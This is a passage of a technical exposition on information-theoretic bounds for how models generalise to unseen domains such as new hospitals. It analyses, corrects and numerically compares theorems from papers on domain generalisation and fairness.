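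Information about pairs is enough to distinguish the two learners. For a loss between 0 and 1, the same 2022 paper bounds the mean squared generalisation gap by 1/n plus a term that depends on how much information the model contains about pairs of training examples. The proof also works for independent source domains, with m in place of n. The coin-tossing learner's model shows that any two of its sources lie on the same side, which is about 0.69 nats of information per pair if the list is long. The constant learner's model contains no information about any pair, so its mean squared gap is at most 1/m. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a gap of 0.1 or more is at most 100/m, which is below 1 when there are more than 100 source hospitals.

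## Bounding the unseen side and joining the two

The target side of the gap is the distance between the target risk $L_t(W)$ and the average risk $L(W)$. It is easier to bound than the training side because training uses no data from the target hospitals. Dong and colleagues assume that the target domains are independent of the source domains. The trained model depends only on the source domains, their examples and the randomness of training, so it is also independent of the target domains. We can therefore fix the model at an arbitrary $w$, prove a bound for that $w$, and average over the models that training might produce. Because the model contains no information about the target hospitals, the bound has no counterpart to the terms $I(W;D_i)$.

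Developers can easily lose this independence. If they train twenty models and keep the one that scores best at the new hospital, they have used that hospital to choose the model, so the chosen model's loss there is no longer an unbiased estimate of L.

### A fixed model on fresh hospitals

Theorem 11 of Dong and colleagues concerns a fixed model w whose loss is σ-sub-Gaussian when examples come from all hospitals pooled together. It states that

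$$P\{|L_t(w)-L(w)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2I(Z;D)},$$

where I(Z;D) is the domain shift, the information that an example Z = (X, Y) carries about its hospital.

The proof compares a single hospital d with the pool. In the inequality derived from Donsker and Varadhan's result, let P be the distribution of examples at d and let Q be the pooled distribution. The model's mean loss is $L_d(w)$ under P and L(w) under Q, so

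$$|L_d(w)-L(w)|\le\sigma\sqrt{2D_{KL}(P_{Z|D=d}\,\|\,P_Z)}.$$

Averaged over hospitals, the KL divergence equals I(Z;D). Since the square root is concave, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}|L_D(w)-L(w)|\le\sigma\sqrt{2I(Z;D)}.$$

The left side is the risk spread of w. For any number of target hospitals, the triangle inequality shows that the mean of $|L_t(w)-L(w)|$ is at most the risk spread, and Markov's inequality completes the proof.

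The bound on the risk spread can be almost exact. Suppose the input is one bit that records whether tumour cells are visible, and the label always equals that bit. Half of all hospitals are type A, where 40% of patches contain tumour, and half are type B, where 60% do. An example gives 0.020 nats of information about its hospital, so with σ = 1/2 the risk spread of any model is at most 0.1003. A model that always answers "no tumour" has an error rate of 0.4 at type A and 0.6 at type B, so its risk spread is 0.1. For one target hospital and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives an upper bound of 1.003, and the probability it bounds is 1.

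As on the training side, the triangle inequality prevents deviations from cancelling, so the bound stays at 1.003 no matter how many independent target hospitals there are. A version based on Chebyshev's inequality does improve as the number of targets grows.

The larger problem is that I(Z;D) counts every difference between hospitals, including ones like the metal token in the X-rays. Suppose each image also carries a stamp that shows the hospital's type but doesn't affect the model's predictions. The losses stay the same, but the domain shift rises to 0.69 nats and the limit on the risk spread rises from 0.10 to 0.59. If the stamp identifies the individual hospital and there are at least eight equally common hospitals, the domain shift is at least log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats. The limit then exceeds 1, so the theorem is vacuous for every ε.

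No training method can change I(Z;D), which is a property of the data. But a network usually consists of an encoder, which turns the input X into a representation R, and a classifier ψ, which takes only R as input. The loss then depends only on R and Y, so the same proof gives a bound with I(R,Y;D) in place of I(Z;D). By the data processing inequality, I(R,Y;D) is at most I(Z;D). An encoder that discards the stamp lowers the limit in the example from 0.59 back to 0.10.

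### The floor that concept shift sets

The domain shift that remains in the representation also has two parts:

$$I(R,Y;D)=I(R;D)+I(Y;D\mid R).$$

The first is covariate shift and the second is concept shift, both now measured in the representation. An encoder can remove covariate shift by discarding whatever distinguishes the hospitals. Concept shift is harder to remove because the same input has different correct answers at different hospitals.

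The way patients are selected can produce it. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure. If the model is trained on patients who complained of chest pain, it overestimates cholesterol for the general population at every level of blood pressure.

Proposition 7 of Dong and colleagues shows that concept shift limits how good any single predictor can be. Let $Q_{Y|X}$ be a predictor that assigns a probability to each label given the input, without being told the hospital. Then

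$$\mathbb{E}_{X,D}\big[D_{KL}(P_{Y|X,D}\,\|\,Q_{Y|X})\big]\ge I(Y;D\mid X).$$

To prove it, fix an input x and split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

$$\log\frac{P(y|x,d)}{Q(y|x)}=\log\frac{P(y|x,d)}{P(y|x)}+\log\frac{P(y|x)}{Q(y|x)}.$$

Averaging over the hospitals and labels that occur with x turns the first logarithm on the right into the mutual information between Y and D at that x. The second becomes the KL divergence of the pooled label distribution from Q, which is at least zero. Averaging over x then gives the result, with equality when Q is the pooled distribution $P_{Y|X}$.

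If the input and the hospital together determine the label, the left side is the average risk under cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If labels are noisy even within a hospital, the noise adds to the risk and the lower bound still holds.

For example, suppose the input is a fair bit, and the label equals that bit at 90% of hospitals and its opposite at the other 10%. The input has the same distribution at every hospital, so there is no covariate shift, and the concept shift is 0.325 nats. The best single predictor gives 90% probability to the label that matches the bit. Its loss is 0.105 nats at hospitals where the label matches the bit and 2.303 where it doesn't, which averages to 0.325 across all hospitals.

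Proposition 7 gives a lower bound on the average risk, not on the gap. The gap is still zero for a predictor that always gives both labels a probability of one half. The proposition implies a gap when the source risk is near zero and the sources make up a large part of the population. Suppose equal numbers of source and target hospitals make up the whole population. The average of the source and target risks then can't fall below I(Y;D|X), so a model with zero source risk has a target risk of at least 2I(Y;D|X).

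Federici and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind for a variable that records only whether an example was selected for training. By their result, the training and test errors, measured as KL divergences, sum to at least twice the concept shift when training and test data have equal weight.

For classification error, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compares the best classifier that has some information about the domain with the best one that pools all domains. The pooled classifier's extra error is at most the probability that the two disagree. In the example where 10% of hospitals are reversed, a classifier that is told the hospital is always right and the pooled one is wrong at every reversed hospital, so they disagree on 10% of cases and the extra error is exactly 0.10.

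However, I(Y;D|X) can be low even when hospitals label differently. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, examine definitions that compare two domains' labelling rules at the same input and then average over one domain's inputs. They show that this average is arbitrary if some of those inputs never occur in the other domain, because the other domain's rule is undefined there. Conditional mutual information avoids this problem because it gives a domain no weight at inputs that the domain never produces. But it is zero if every input reveals its hospital, whatever the labels are.

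The X-ray hospitals come close to this. A network could identify which hospital a film came from more than 99.9% of the time, so with equal numbers of films from each, the concept shift is below 0.008 nats, however differently the two hospitals label their films. A model could reach this low floor by learning a separate rule for each hospital, but those rules would not help at a third hospital.

### A bound without the concept-shift term

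Theorem 12 of Dong and colleagues replaces the information about labels with the lowest risk that any function of the representation could achieve,

$$L^*=\min_{f^*}L(f^*),$$

where f* ranges over all functions from representations to labels. For a fixed classifier ψ and a loss between 0 and M,

$$P\{L_t(\psi)-L(\psi)\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac{M}{\varepsilon\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(R;D)}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}L^*.$$

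The theorem also requires the loss to be symmetric and to satisfy the triangle inequality. The error indicator and absolute error meet both conditions. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since it treats predictions and labels differently.

The proof starts with how much ψ disagrees with the best function f*. Write $L_d(\psi,f^*)$ for the mean of $\ell(\psi(R),f^*(R))$ at hospital d, and $L(\psi,f^*)$ for its mean over all hospitals. The true label does not appear in this disagreement, so only the distribution of R can make it vary between hospitals. The argument for Theorem 11, with σ = M/2, therefore gives

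$$\mathbb{E}|L_D(\psi,f^*)-L(\psi,f^*)|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(R;D)}.$$

Next, the triangle inequality for the loss brings the labels back. At any hospital, the loss of ψ differs from its disagreement with f* by at most the loss of f* itself. The same holds for the averages over all hospitals, so

$$|L_d(\psi)-L(\psi)|\le|L_d(\psi,f^*)-L(\psi,f^*)|+L_d(f^*)+L(f^*).$$

Averaged over hospitals, each of the last two terms equals L*. The result is a limit on the risk spread:

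$$\mathbb{E}|L_D(\psi)-L(\psi)|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(R;D)}+2L^*.$$

The triangle inequality over target hospitals and Markov's inequality then give the theorem. Dong and colleagues state it only for a target risk above the average, but the proof also covers a target risk below the average. The limit on the risk spread also provides what was missing from Theorem 8 on the training side.

Theorem 12 is not always tighter than Theorem 11 applied to the representation. The table compares their bounds on the risk spread for a one-bit representation and a loss of 0 or 1.

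| Case | I(R;D) | I(Y;D\|R) | L* | Limit from Theorem 11 | Limit from Theorem 12 | True risk spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour rate 40% or 60%; model always answers "no tumour" | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One hospital in ten reverses the label; model follows the bit | 0 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Identical hospitals, 2% of labels wrong at random | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

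In the last case every hospital is the same and no gap can arise, yet the bound in Theorem 12 still includes the label noise. This is because L* can be equally large whether labels are unpredictable everywhere or follow different rules at different hospitals.

L* also limits what matching representations can achieve. Suppose half of all hospitals reverse the label and a stamp shows which ones do. With the stamp, a classifier can be right every time, so L* = 0, but the representation carries 0.69 nats about the hospital's type. If the encoder removes the stamp, the representations match and I(R;D) falls to zero. The 0.69 nats then reappear as concept shift and L* rises to one half, so Theorem 12 is vacuous. Federici and colleagues also warn that making a representation independent of the domain can increase concept shift and test error.

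### The combined inequality

The average risk L connects the two sides. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and divide the allowed gap ε into λε for the training side and (1 − λ)ε for the target side. If both sides stay within their shares, source risk and target risk differ by at most ε. A large gap therefore requires at least one side to exceed its share, and the union bound, which says that the probability of either of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities, gives

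$$P\{|L_t-L_s|\ge\varepsilon\}\le P\{|L_s-L|\ge\lambda\varepsilon\}+P\{|L_t-L|\ge(1-\lambda)\varepsilon\}.$$

Theorem 8 bounds the first probability and Theorem 12 the second. The risk spread appears in both, once divided by λε and once by (1 − λ)ε. Since 1/λ + 1/(1 − λ) = 1/(λ(1 − λ)), the two contributions merge, and the result is inequality (3) of Dong and colleagues:

$$P\{|L_t(W)-L_s(W)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac{M}{m\varepsilon\lambda\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\lambda(1-\lambda)}\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(R;D)}+2L^*\right).$$

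Training produces both the encoder and the classifier, so $\sqrt{I(R;D)}$ and L* here denote their averages over training runs, measured with each run's encoder held fixed. The inequality requires that the source and target hospitals come from the same meta-distribution, that the two groups be independent of each other, and that the loss satisfy the conditions of Theorem 12. Hospitals within each group may depend on one another.

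Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, every information term is 0.01 nats, L* = 0 and λ = 1/2. For ε = 0.5, the first term is 0.28 and the second is 0.57. The inequality therefore bounds the chance of a gap of 0.5 or more at 0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85, or 85%.

Guaranteeing a gap below ten percentage points with 95% probability would require every information term to fall to about 1.4 millionths of a nat. Choosing λ optimally (about 0.59) raises this limit only to 1.5 millionths. If half of all hospitals are type A and half are type B, a classifier using a representation with 1.4 millionths of a nat of information could identify the type correctly only about 50.08% of the time. Detecting so small an advantage over chance at two standard errors would take about 1.4 million images, so one image from each of several thousand hospitals would be far too few.

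Part of this looseness comes from the way the two sides are joined, and it is avoidable. The proofs of Theorems 8 and 12 bound the means of $|L_s-L|$ and $|L_t-L|$ before they apply Markov's inequality. The mean of $|L_t-L_s|$ is at most the sum of those two means, so we can add them first and apply Markov's inequality once:

$$P\{|L_t(W)-L_s(W)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac{M}{m\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}+\sqrt2M\sqrt{I(R;D)}+4L^*\right).$$

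This version is not in Dong and colleagues' paper. It uses the same assumptions, has no λ to choose, and is never worse than inequality (3) with the best λ. When all the information terms are equal and L* = 0, its bound is half that of inequality (3) at λ = 1/2.

| Each information term (nats) | Inequality (3), ε = 0.5 | Inequality (3), ε = 0.1 | Markov applied once, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 4.24 | 2.12 |
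| 0.001 | 0.27 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.0000014 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The single application of Markov's inequality reaches 5% at 5.6 millionths of a nat, four times the information that inequality (3) allows. This is still far less than any amount measured in a real network. For most of the large pathology models mentioned earlier, the medical centre can be predicted from the features with 93% accuracy. Such features carry at least 0.44 nats, even if there are only two equally common centres.

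The requirement on L* is just as strict. With λ = 1/2, L* contributes 8L*/ε to inequality (3). At ε = 0.1, a best achievable error rate of 1.25% makes the bound vacuous even when all the information terms are zero, and bounding the failure probability at 5% requires an L* below about one error in 1,600. Few medical datasets have labels that clean. On Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits whose makers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, L* is 0.25.

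Dong and colleagues use the inequality mainly to guide training. It suggests that a learner should reduce the information in both the model and the representation, because either can keep the bound high on its own. This advice doesn't depend on the constants, but a bound above 1 can't show that following the advice will reduce the gap.

### Source representations in place of target ones

A developer can't measure I(R;D) directly, because it depends on how the encoder represents hospitals that weren't used in training. Many methods instead match the source hospitals' representations to each other. These representations may look more alike than those of new hospitals, since the encoder was trained on the source hospitals.

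Proposition 13 limits the difference. Let $R_i$ be the representation of an example from source hospital $D_i$, and let R be the representation of an example from a fresh hospital D. The symmetrised KL divergence, SKL, is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. Then

$$\mathrm{SKL}(P_{R,D}\,\|\,P_{R_i,D_i})\le\log(B)\sqrt{2I(W;D_i)},$$

where B is the largest ratio, in either direction, between the two joint densities.

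The proof applies the lemma behind Theorem 8 to the logarithm of the density ratio. This logarithm lies between −log B and log B, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ = log B. Its average for a fresh hospital is one of the two KL divergences, and its average for a source hospital is the negative of the other, so the difference between the averages is the symmetrised divergence. If the model carries no information about source hospital i, the two distributions are the same.

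The 2024 preprint by Dong and colleagues gave only the order of this bound, $O(\sqrt{I(W;D_i)})$, under "mild conditions". The journal version specifies that the density ratio must be bounded. This condition can fail in the situation that worries developers. For example, an encoder might learn to remove the stain colours of its source hospitals but leave unfamiliar stains unchanged. The source representations then match one another, but a new hospital's representations fall where no source representation does. B is then infinite, so the proposition gives no limit.

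Even with a moderate B of 10 and $I(W;D_i)$ at 1.4 millionths of a nat, the proposition allows a divergence of 0.0038 nats. That is more than 2,700 times the maximum I(R;D) that the 5% guarantee above permits.

There is also a mismatch between Proposition 13, which compares distributions pooled over training runs, and Theorem 12, which depends on the information that one particular encoder reveals. Suppose that training includes a fair coin toss, and the encoder outputs the hospital's type on heads and the opposite type on tails. Either encoder reveals the type completely, so the value to use in Theorem 12 is 0.69 nats. But pooled over both outcomes, the representation is independent of the hospital. The coin is independent of the sources, so $I(W;D_i)$ is zero and Proposition 13 correctly implies that the pooled distributions are the same for source and fresh hospitals.

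A developer who compared the source representations within one run would notice the problem in this example if the sources included both types. But Proposition 13 doesn't establish how well such a comparison predicts what the same encoder will reveal about a new hospital.

### Risk and fairness on an unseen domain

*Fair Domain Generalization* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools to bound both the risk on an unseen domain and how unequally a model treats groups of people there. It assumes a distribution over a set of domains that contains both the sources and the target, but its bounds use the distribution only to weight the sources. Each bound holds for one particular target and includes a term for that target's distance from the training data.

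Let J be the source domain that supplied an example, Ŷ the model's prediction, $\bar P$ the mixture of the source distributions, and $P_t$ the target distribution. For a loss between 0 and M, their first theorem states that

$$L_t\le L_s+M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_t,\bar P)+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(J;\hat Y,Y)}.$$

TV is the total variation distance. The proof compares the target with each source domain through the mixture and averages over the sources. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the average distance between the sources and the mixture in terms of mutual information.

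Lian and colleagues conclude that a learner should make its predictions carry less information about the source domain. However, their theorem also holds without the information term. The source risk is by definition the expected loss under the mixture $\bar P$, and for a loss in [0, M], the expected losses under $\bar P$ and $P_t$ differ by at most M times the total variation distance between the two distributions. The information term appears only because the proof handles the source domains one at a time.

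The bound still includes the distance to the target, which Lian and colleagues describe as uncontrollable because the target distribution is unknown. This distance is also likely to be large. If a classifier can tell target images from source images 99.9% of the time when both are equally common, the total variation distance is at least 0.998. The theorem then allows the error rate to rise by almost 100 percentage points.

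Their measure of unfairness is the violation of equalised odds. Among cases with the same correct label, it measures how differently a model's predictions are distributed in two groups, then averages over labels and pairs of groups. It runs from 0 to 1. For k labels and q groups G, with $p_{\min}$ the share of the rarest combination of label and group, their second theorem limits the violation on the target to

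$$\frac{\sqrt{2I(G;\hat Y\mid Y,J)}+\sqrt{2I(J;\hat Y\mid Y,G)}}{kq\,p_{\min}}+\frac{2}{kq}\sum_{y,g}\mathrm{TV}\big(P_t^{X|y,g},\bar P^{X|y,g}\big).$$

The first information term measures how much predictions reveal about a person's group within a source domain. The second measures how much they reveal about the domain within a group. A rare combination of label and group makes the bound much weaker. For example, with two labels and two groups, a combination that makes up 1% of the data multiplies the information terms by 25.

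As stated, this theorem is not true in general. Suppose two source hospitals are equally large, and 99.9% of patients belong to group a at the first and to group b at the second. Two labels are equally common in each group at both hospitals, and the model answers "positive" for everyone in group a and "negative" for everyone in group b. If each group's inputs are the same at every hospital, including the target, the distance terms are zero. The first information term is only 0.008 nats, because the hospital almost determines a patient's group. The second is zero, because every patient within a group gets the same answer. The theorem therefore limits the violation at the target to about 0.13, but the actual violation is 1, the highest possible value.

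The error comes from a proof step that weights each source domain by its share of one combination of label and group, then uses that weight for every combination. The step is valid when all source domains have the same mix of labels and groups, so the theorem holds if that condition is added.

Lian and colleagues also tested a training method based on the two theorems. It penalises a different measure of dependence, which is easier to estimate than mutual information. In one task, models learned to recognise facial expressions in photographs of adults and were then tested on photographs of children aged nine or under, with groups defined by perceived race.

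| Training method | Accuracy on children | Equalised-odds violation |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss only | 62.8% | 15.0% |
| With a penalty for domain information | 69.8% | 15.2% |
| With a penalty for group information | 59.4% | 14.8% |
| With both penalties | 68.9% | 8.4% |

The penalty for domain information also raised accuracy in their other two tasks, by 6.8 points for hair colour and 5.0 points for toxic comments. Since the risk theorem holds without its information term, these experiments are better evidence for the penalty than the theorem is. On its own, the penalty left unfairness nearly unchanged in the face task and increased it by one point for toxic comments. In all three tasks, unfairness fell substantially only when the researchers used both penalties.

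## Sharper tail bounds and finite samples

A guarantee about an average over hospitals should improve as the number of hospitals grows, and a much smaller failure probability δ should require only a slightly larger ε. In inequality (3), however, the risk-spread term is the same for any number of hospitals, and ε is proportional to 1/δ, so cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% makes the guaranteed gap 100 times as wide. The same cut would make it 10 times as wide with Chebyshev's inequality and only 1.5 times as wide with Hoeffding's.

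Dong and colleagues give further theorems meant to achieve both of these improvements and to account for finite samples. The one based on Chebyshev's inequality works as stated, but several of the others are vacuous or contain errors. The checks, repairs and numerical comparisons below are not in their paper.

### More unseen hospitals

Theorem 18 adds one assumption to those of Theorem 11, that the target domains are independent. For a fixed model w, it states that

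$$P\{|L_t(w)-L(w)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac{2\sigma^2 I(Z;D)}{m'\varepsilon^2}.$$

As in Theorem 11, the proof first bounds the gap between one hospital's risk and the average by $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{KL}}$. Squaring this bound and averaging over hospitals shows that the variance of a hospital's risk is at most 2σ²I(Z;D). Averaging over m′ independent hospitals divides this variance by m′, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives the theorem.

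Suppose σ = 0.5, the domain shift is 0.02 nats and ε = 0.2. Theorem 11, which relies on Markov's inequality, gives an upper bound of 0.5 for any number of target hospitals. Theorem 18 gives 0.25 for one target hospital and 0.025 for ten.

For a single target hospital, Theorem 18's bound is always the square of Theorem 11's, so it is better whenever Theorem 11's is below 1. Markov's inequality did better than Chebyshev's in some earlier examples because it used the true mean distance. Here both inequalities start from the domain shift, and the limit on the variance is the square of the limit on the mean. The squared bound doesn't need independence, because an average over dependent hospitals never varies more than a single hospital does. When the loss is an error rate, with ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the domain shift can be as high as 0.001 nats under Theorem 18, compared with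 0.00005 under Theorem 11.

The variance limit from the proof can also go into Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the range. If v is an upper limit on the variance of a hospital's risk and the loss lies in [0, M], then

$$P\{|L_t(w)-L(w)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{m'\varepsilon^2}{2v+2M\varepsilon/3}\Big).$$

The table continues the example, with M = 1 and v = 2σ²I(Z;D) = 0.01.

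| Target hospitals (m′) | Theorem 11 | Theorem 18 | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 | below 0.000001 |

Theorem 18 gives the lowest bound for fewer than 20 hospitals, and Bernstein's inequality gives the lowest for 20 or more. All of these bounds apply only to the average over the target hospitals. With ten independent targets, the average is within 0.2 of L at least 97.5% of the time, but under the same variance limit, the probability that at least one of the ten hospitals differs from L by 0.2 or more can be as high as 94%.

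Theorem 19 is the corresponding result for a representation, with I(R;D) in place of I(Z;D). It bounds the probability that the target risk of a classifier ψ exceeds its average risk by ε plus the lowest possible value of $L_t(f^*)+L(f^*)$. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to the disagreement between ψ and f*. This is valid only if f* is chosen before the target hospitals are known, but the minimum in the theorem lets f* depend on them. The proof works if f* is the function with the lowest average risk, but the sum $L_t(f^*)+L(f^*)$ then varies with the targets. If the representation fully determines the label, the sum is zero and the bound is M²I(R;D)/(2m′ε²).

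Dong and colleagues also give a version that depends only on the loss ℓ of a random example. For losses in [0, M], the probability of a difference of ε or more is at most M²I(ℓ;D)/(2ε²). A stamp that identifies the hospital no longer affects the bound unless it affects the model's errors. For the earlier model, with 5% error at four hospitals in five and 30% at the rest, the errors contain 0.044 nats of information about the hospital. This limits the variance of the model's risk to 0.022, compared with a true value of 0.01. But calculating I(ℓ;D) requires the error rate at every kind of hospital, and those rates are enough to calculate the variance directly.

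### A smaller failure probability

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use "high-probability" for guarantees that depend only logarithmically on the failure probability. A "single-draw" guarantee covers the one model that training returned, rather than an average over the models it might have returned from the same data. Theorem 24 of Dong and colleagues is meant to provide both for the training side.

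It replaces mutual information with the information density,

$$\imath(w;d)=\log\frac{P(W=w\mid D_i=d)}{P(W=w)},$$

which compares how often training produces model w when source i is hospital d with how often it produces w overall. For continuous models, densities replace the probabilities. Suppose again that half of all hospitals are type A and half are type B, and that the model records one hospital's type correctly nine times in ten. The information density is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 when the record is right and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 when it is wrong. Its average is the mutual information, 0.37 nats.

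For a loss in [0, M] and any λ between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|L(W)-L_s(W)|\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\frac{M^2}{2\lambda}\Big(\imath(W;D_i)+\log\frac{m}{\delta\sqrt{1-\lambda}}\Big)}.$$

The dependence on δ is logarithmic, but the bound is vacuous in the easiest possible case. If the learner ignores its data, every information density is zero, and the bound is below M only if

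$$\log\frac m\delta<2\lambda+\tfrac12\log(1-\lambda).$$

The right side has a maximum of 0.807, at λ = 3/4, so m/δ would have to be below 2.24. With three or more source hospitals, the bound therefore exceeds M for every δ and every λ. Even with a single source hospital, δ would have to be above 0.44.

A learner that uses its data can have negative information densities, which lower the bound, but a density falls below −t with probability at most $e^{-t}$. The average of the m terms can fall below M only if at least one term does, and adding up the probabilities shows that this happens in at most 2.24δ of training runs. At δ = 0.05, the theorem is vacuous in at least 89% of runs, for any learner and any number of hospitals supplying data.

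The problem is that the proof treats each source hospital separately. The loss at one hospital doesn't get closer to the average when other hospitals join, and the union bound over hospitals adds log m. No proof that uses only the separate densities could fix this. In the 2022 construction by Harutyunyan and colleagues, the density for each training example is zero, yet the gap is often large, even for arbitrarily large training sets. If we treat each example as a domain that contains only that example, the construction shows that no bound based only on separate densities can shrink to zero as m grows. The model does, however, contain a great deal of information about the training set as a whole.

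Theorem 25 is the counterpart for target hospitals. It states that for a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|L(w)-L_t(w)|\le\frac1{m'}\sum_{k=1}^{m'}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}\Big(D_{KL}(P_{Z|D'_k}\,\|\,P_Z)+\log\frac{m'}{\delta\sqrt{1-\lambda}}\Big)}.$$

This adds nothing to the proof of Theorem 18, which already bounds the difference at each hospital by $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{KL}}$ with certainty. Averaging those bounds gives a smaller bound with no failure probability.

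### Treating the source hospitals together

The two lemmas behind Theorem 24 give a useful bound if we apply them once to all source domains together. This requires the source domains to be independent. For a fixed model w, the source risk is then an average of m independent losses in [0, M], with mean L(w). Lemma 37 of Dong and colleagues gives

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\frac{2m\lambda}{M^2}\big(L_s(w)-L(w)\big)^2\Big)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}}.$$

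This would be an equality for a normal variable with standard deviation $M/(2\sqrt m)$. The factor $m$ appears in the exponent because deviations at different hospitals cancel, which the proof of Theorem 24 does not use.

Lemma 36 extends the result to a model that depends on its sources. Let $\bar D_s$ be a fresh set of m hospitals, independent of the model. For any function f, with probability at least 1 − δ,

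$$f(W,D_s)\le\imath(W;D_s)+\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\,e^{f(W,\bar D_s)}}{\delta}.$$

The proof starts with the average of $e^{f-\imath}$ over models and the hospitals they were trained on. The factor $e^{-\imath}$ cancels their dependence, so this average is at most the average of $e^f$ over models paired with fresh hospitals. Markov's inequality then limits how often $e^{f-\imath}$ can be large, and taking logarithms gives the lemma. Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound here because it is applied to an exponential, so the logarithm turns 1/δ into log(1/δ).

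Setting f to the exponent in Lemma 37 and rearranging gives the repaired bound:

$$|L(W)-L_s(W)|\le\sqrt{\frac{M^2}{2m\lambda}\Big(\imath(W;D_s)+\log\frac{1}{\delta\sqrt{1-\lambda}}\Big)}.$$

This bound uses one density for the whole set of source hospitals, has no log m term, and has a factor of m in the denominator. The table compares it with Theorem 24 for M = 1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.9. The majority learner from earlier, which specialises in whichever of two types is more common among its sources, has a joint density of exactly log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats in every run.

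| Source hospitals (m) | Theorem 24, learner ignores data | Repaired, learner ignores data | Repaired, majority learner | Repaired, joint density of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.62 |
| 11 | 1.91 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 2.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 1,001 | 2.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

For the majority learner, 269 source hospitals are enough to keep the source risk within 0.1 of the average risk with 95% probability. Under Theorem 8, it takes more than 6,000 hospitals for the information term alone to fall to 0.05. Lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.05% raises the number of hospitals required only from 269 to 525. Hoeffding's inequality would give 185 hospitals at 5%, but it applies only to a model chosen in advance.

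The repaired bound also holds for the coin-tossing learner, whose gap is 0.1 in every run even though it has no information about any single source. If the list of hospitals is long, the joint density is about (m − 1) log 2, which grows with m and keeps the bound from shrinking to zero. The losses lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so we can replace M with 0.2. With λ close to 1, the bound approaches 0.118 as m grows, slightly above the true gap.

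For the same reason, the bound is of little use for a network when all of its sources can be identified from its weights. If ten independent draws from 1,000 equally likely hospitals give ten different ones, and which ten can be read from the weights, the joint density is 54 nats and the bound at δ = 0.05 is 1.8. As with the per-domain information, nobody can calculate this density for a large network in practice.

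Where the joint density is small, combining the repaired bound with Theorem 18 improves the whole guarantee. For the majority learner with 269 source hospitals and the earlier domain shift of 0.02 nats, the source risk differs from L by at least 0.1 with probability at most 0.05, and the risk at one target hospital differs from L by at least 0.2 with probability at most 0.25. The probability of a gap of at least 0.3 is therefore at most 0.30, or 0.075 for the average of ten target hospitals. Inequality (3) gives a bound above 1 at λ = 1/2 when we use the same domain shift to limit the risk spread. Applying Markov's inequality once, as in the earlier improvement, gives a bound of 0.75 for any number of targets.

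### Finite samples from each hospital

These bounds use the source risk, but the developer observes only the empirical risk, written $\hat L(W)$. Theorem 22 bounds the expected difference between the empirical risk and the average risk:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\hat L(W)-\mathbb{E}L(W)\big|\le\frac{M}{m\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}+\frac{M}{mn\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{I(W;Z_{ij}\mid D_i)}.$$

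Here $Z_{ij}$ is example j from hospital i. The first term accounts for the choice of hospitals, and the second accounts for the choice of examples within them. The proof applies the lemma behind Theorem 8 to each example together with its hospital. The mutual information between the model and that pair is $I(W;D_i)+I(W;Z_{ij}|D_i)$. The bound splits into two terms because the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots.

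Suppose M = 1, ten hospitals supply 10,000 patients each, and the model contains 0.02 nats of information about each hospital and 1,000 nats about the patients beyond what the hospitals' identities reveal. The first term is 0.1 and the second is at most 0.07. With a million patients per hospital and the same total information, the second term is at most 0.007, but the first is still 0.1.

Separating the two sources of error makes the bound easier to interpret but looser. The loss on an example depends only on the model and the example, so the lemma also gives a bound with the single term $\sqrt{I(W;Z_{ij})}$ for each example. This bound is never larger than the separated one, because an example alone contains no more information about the model than the example and its hospital together.

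Theorem 22 also includes a tail bound:

$$P\big\{|\mathbb{E}\hat L(W)-\mathbb{E}L(W)|\ge\varepsilon\big\}\le\frac{M^2}{mn\varepsilon^2}\big(I(W;S)+\log3\big),$$

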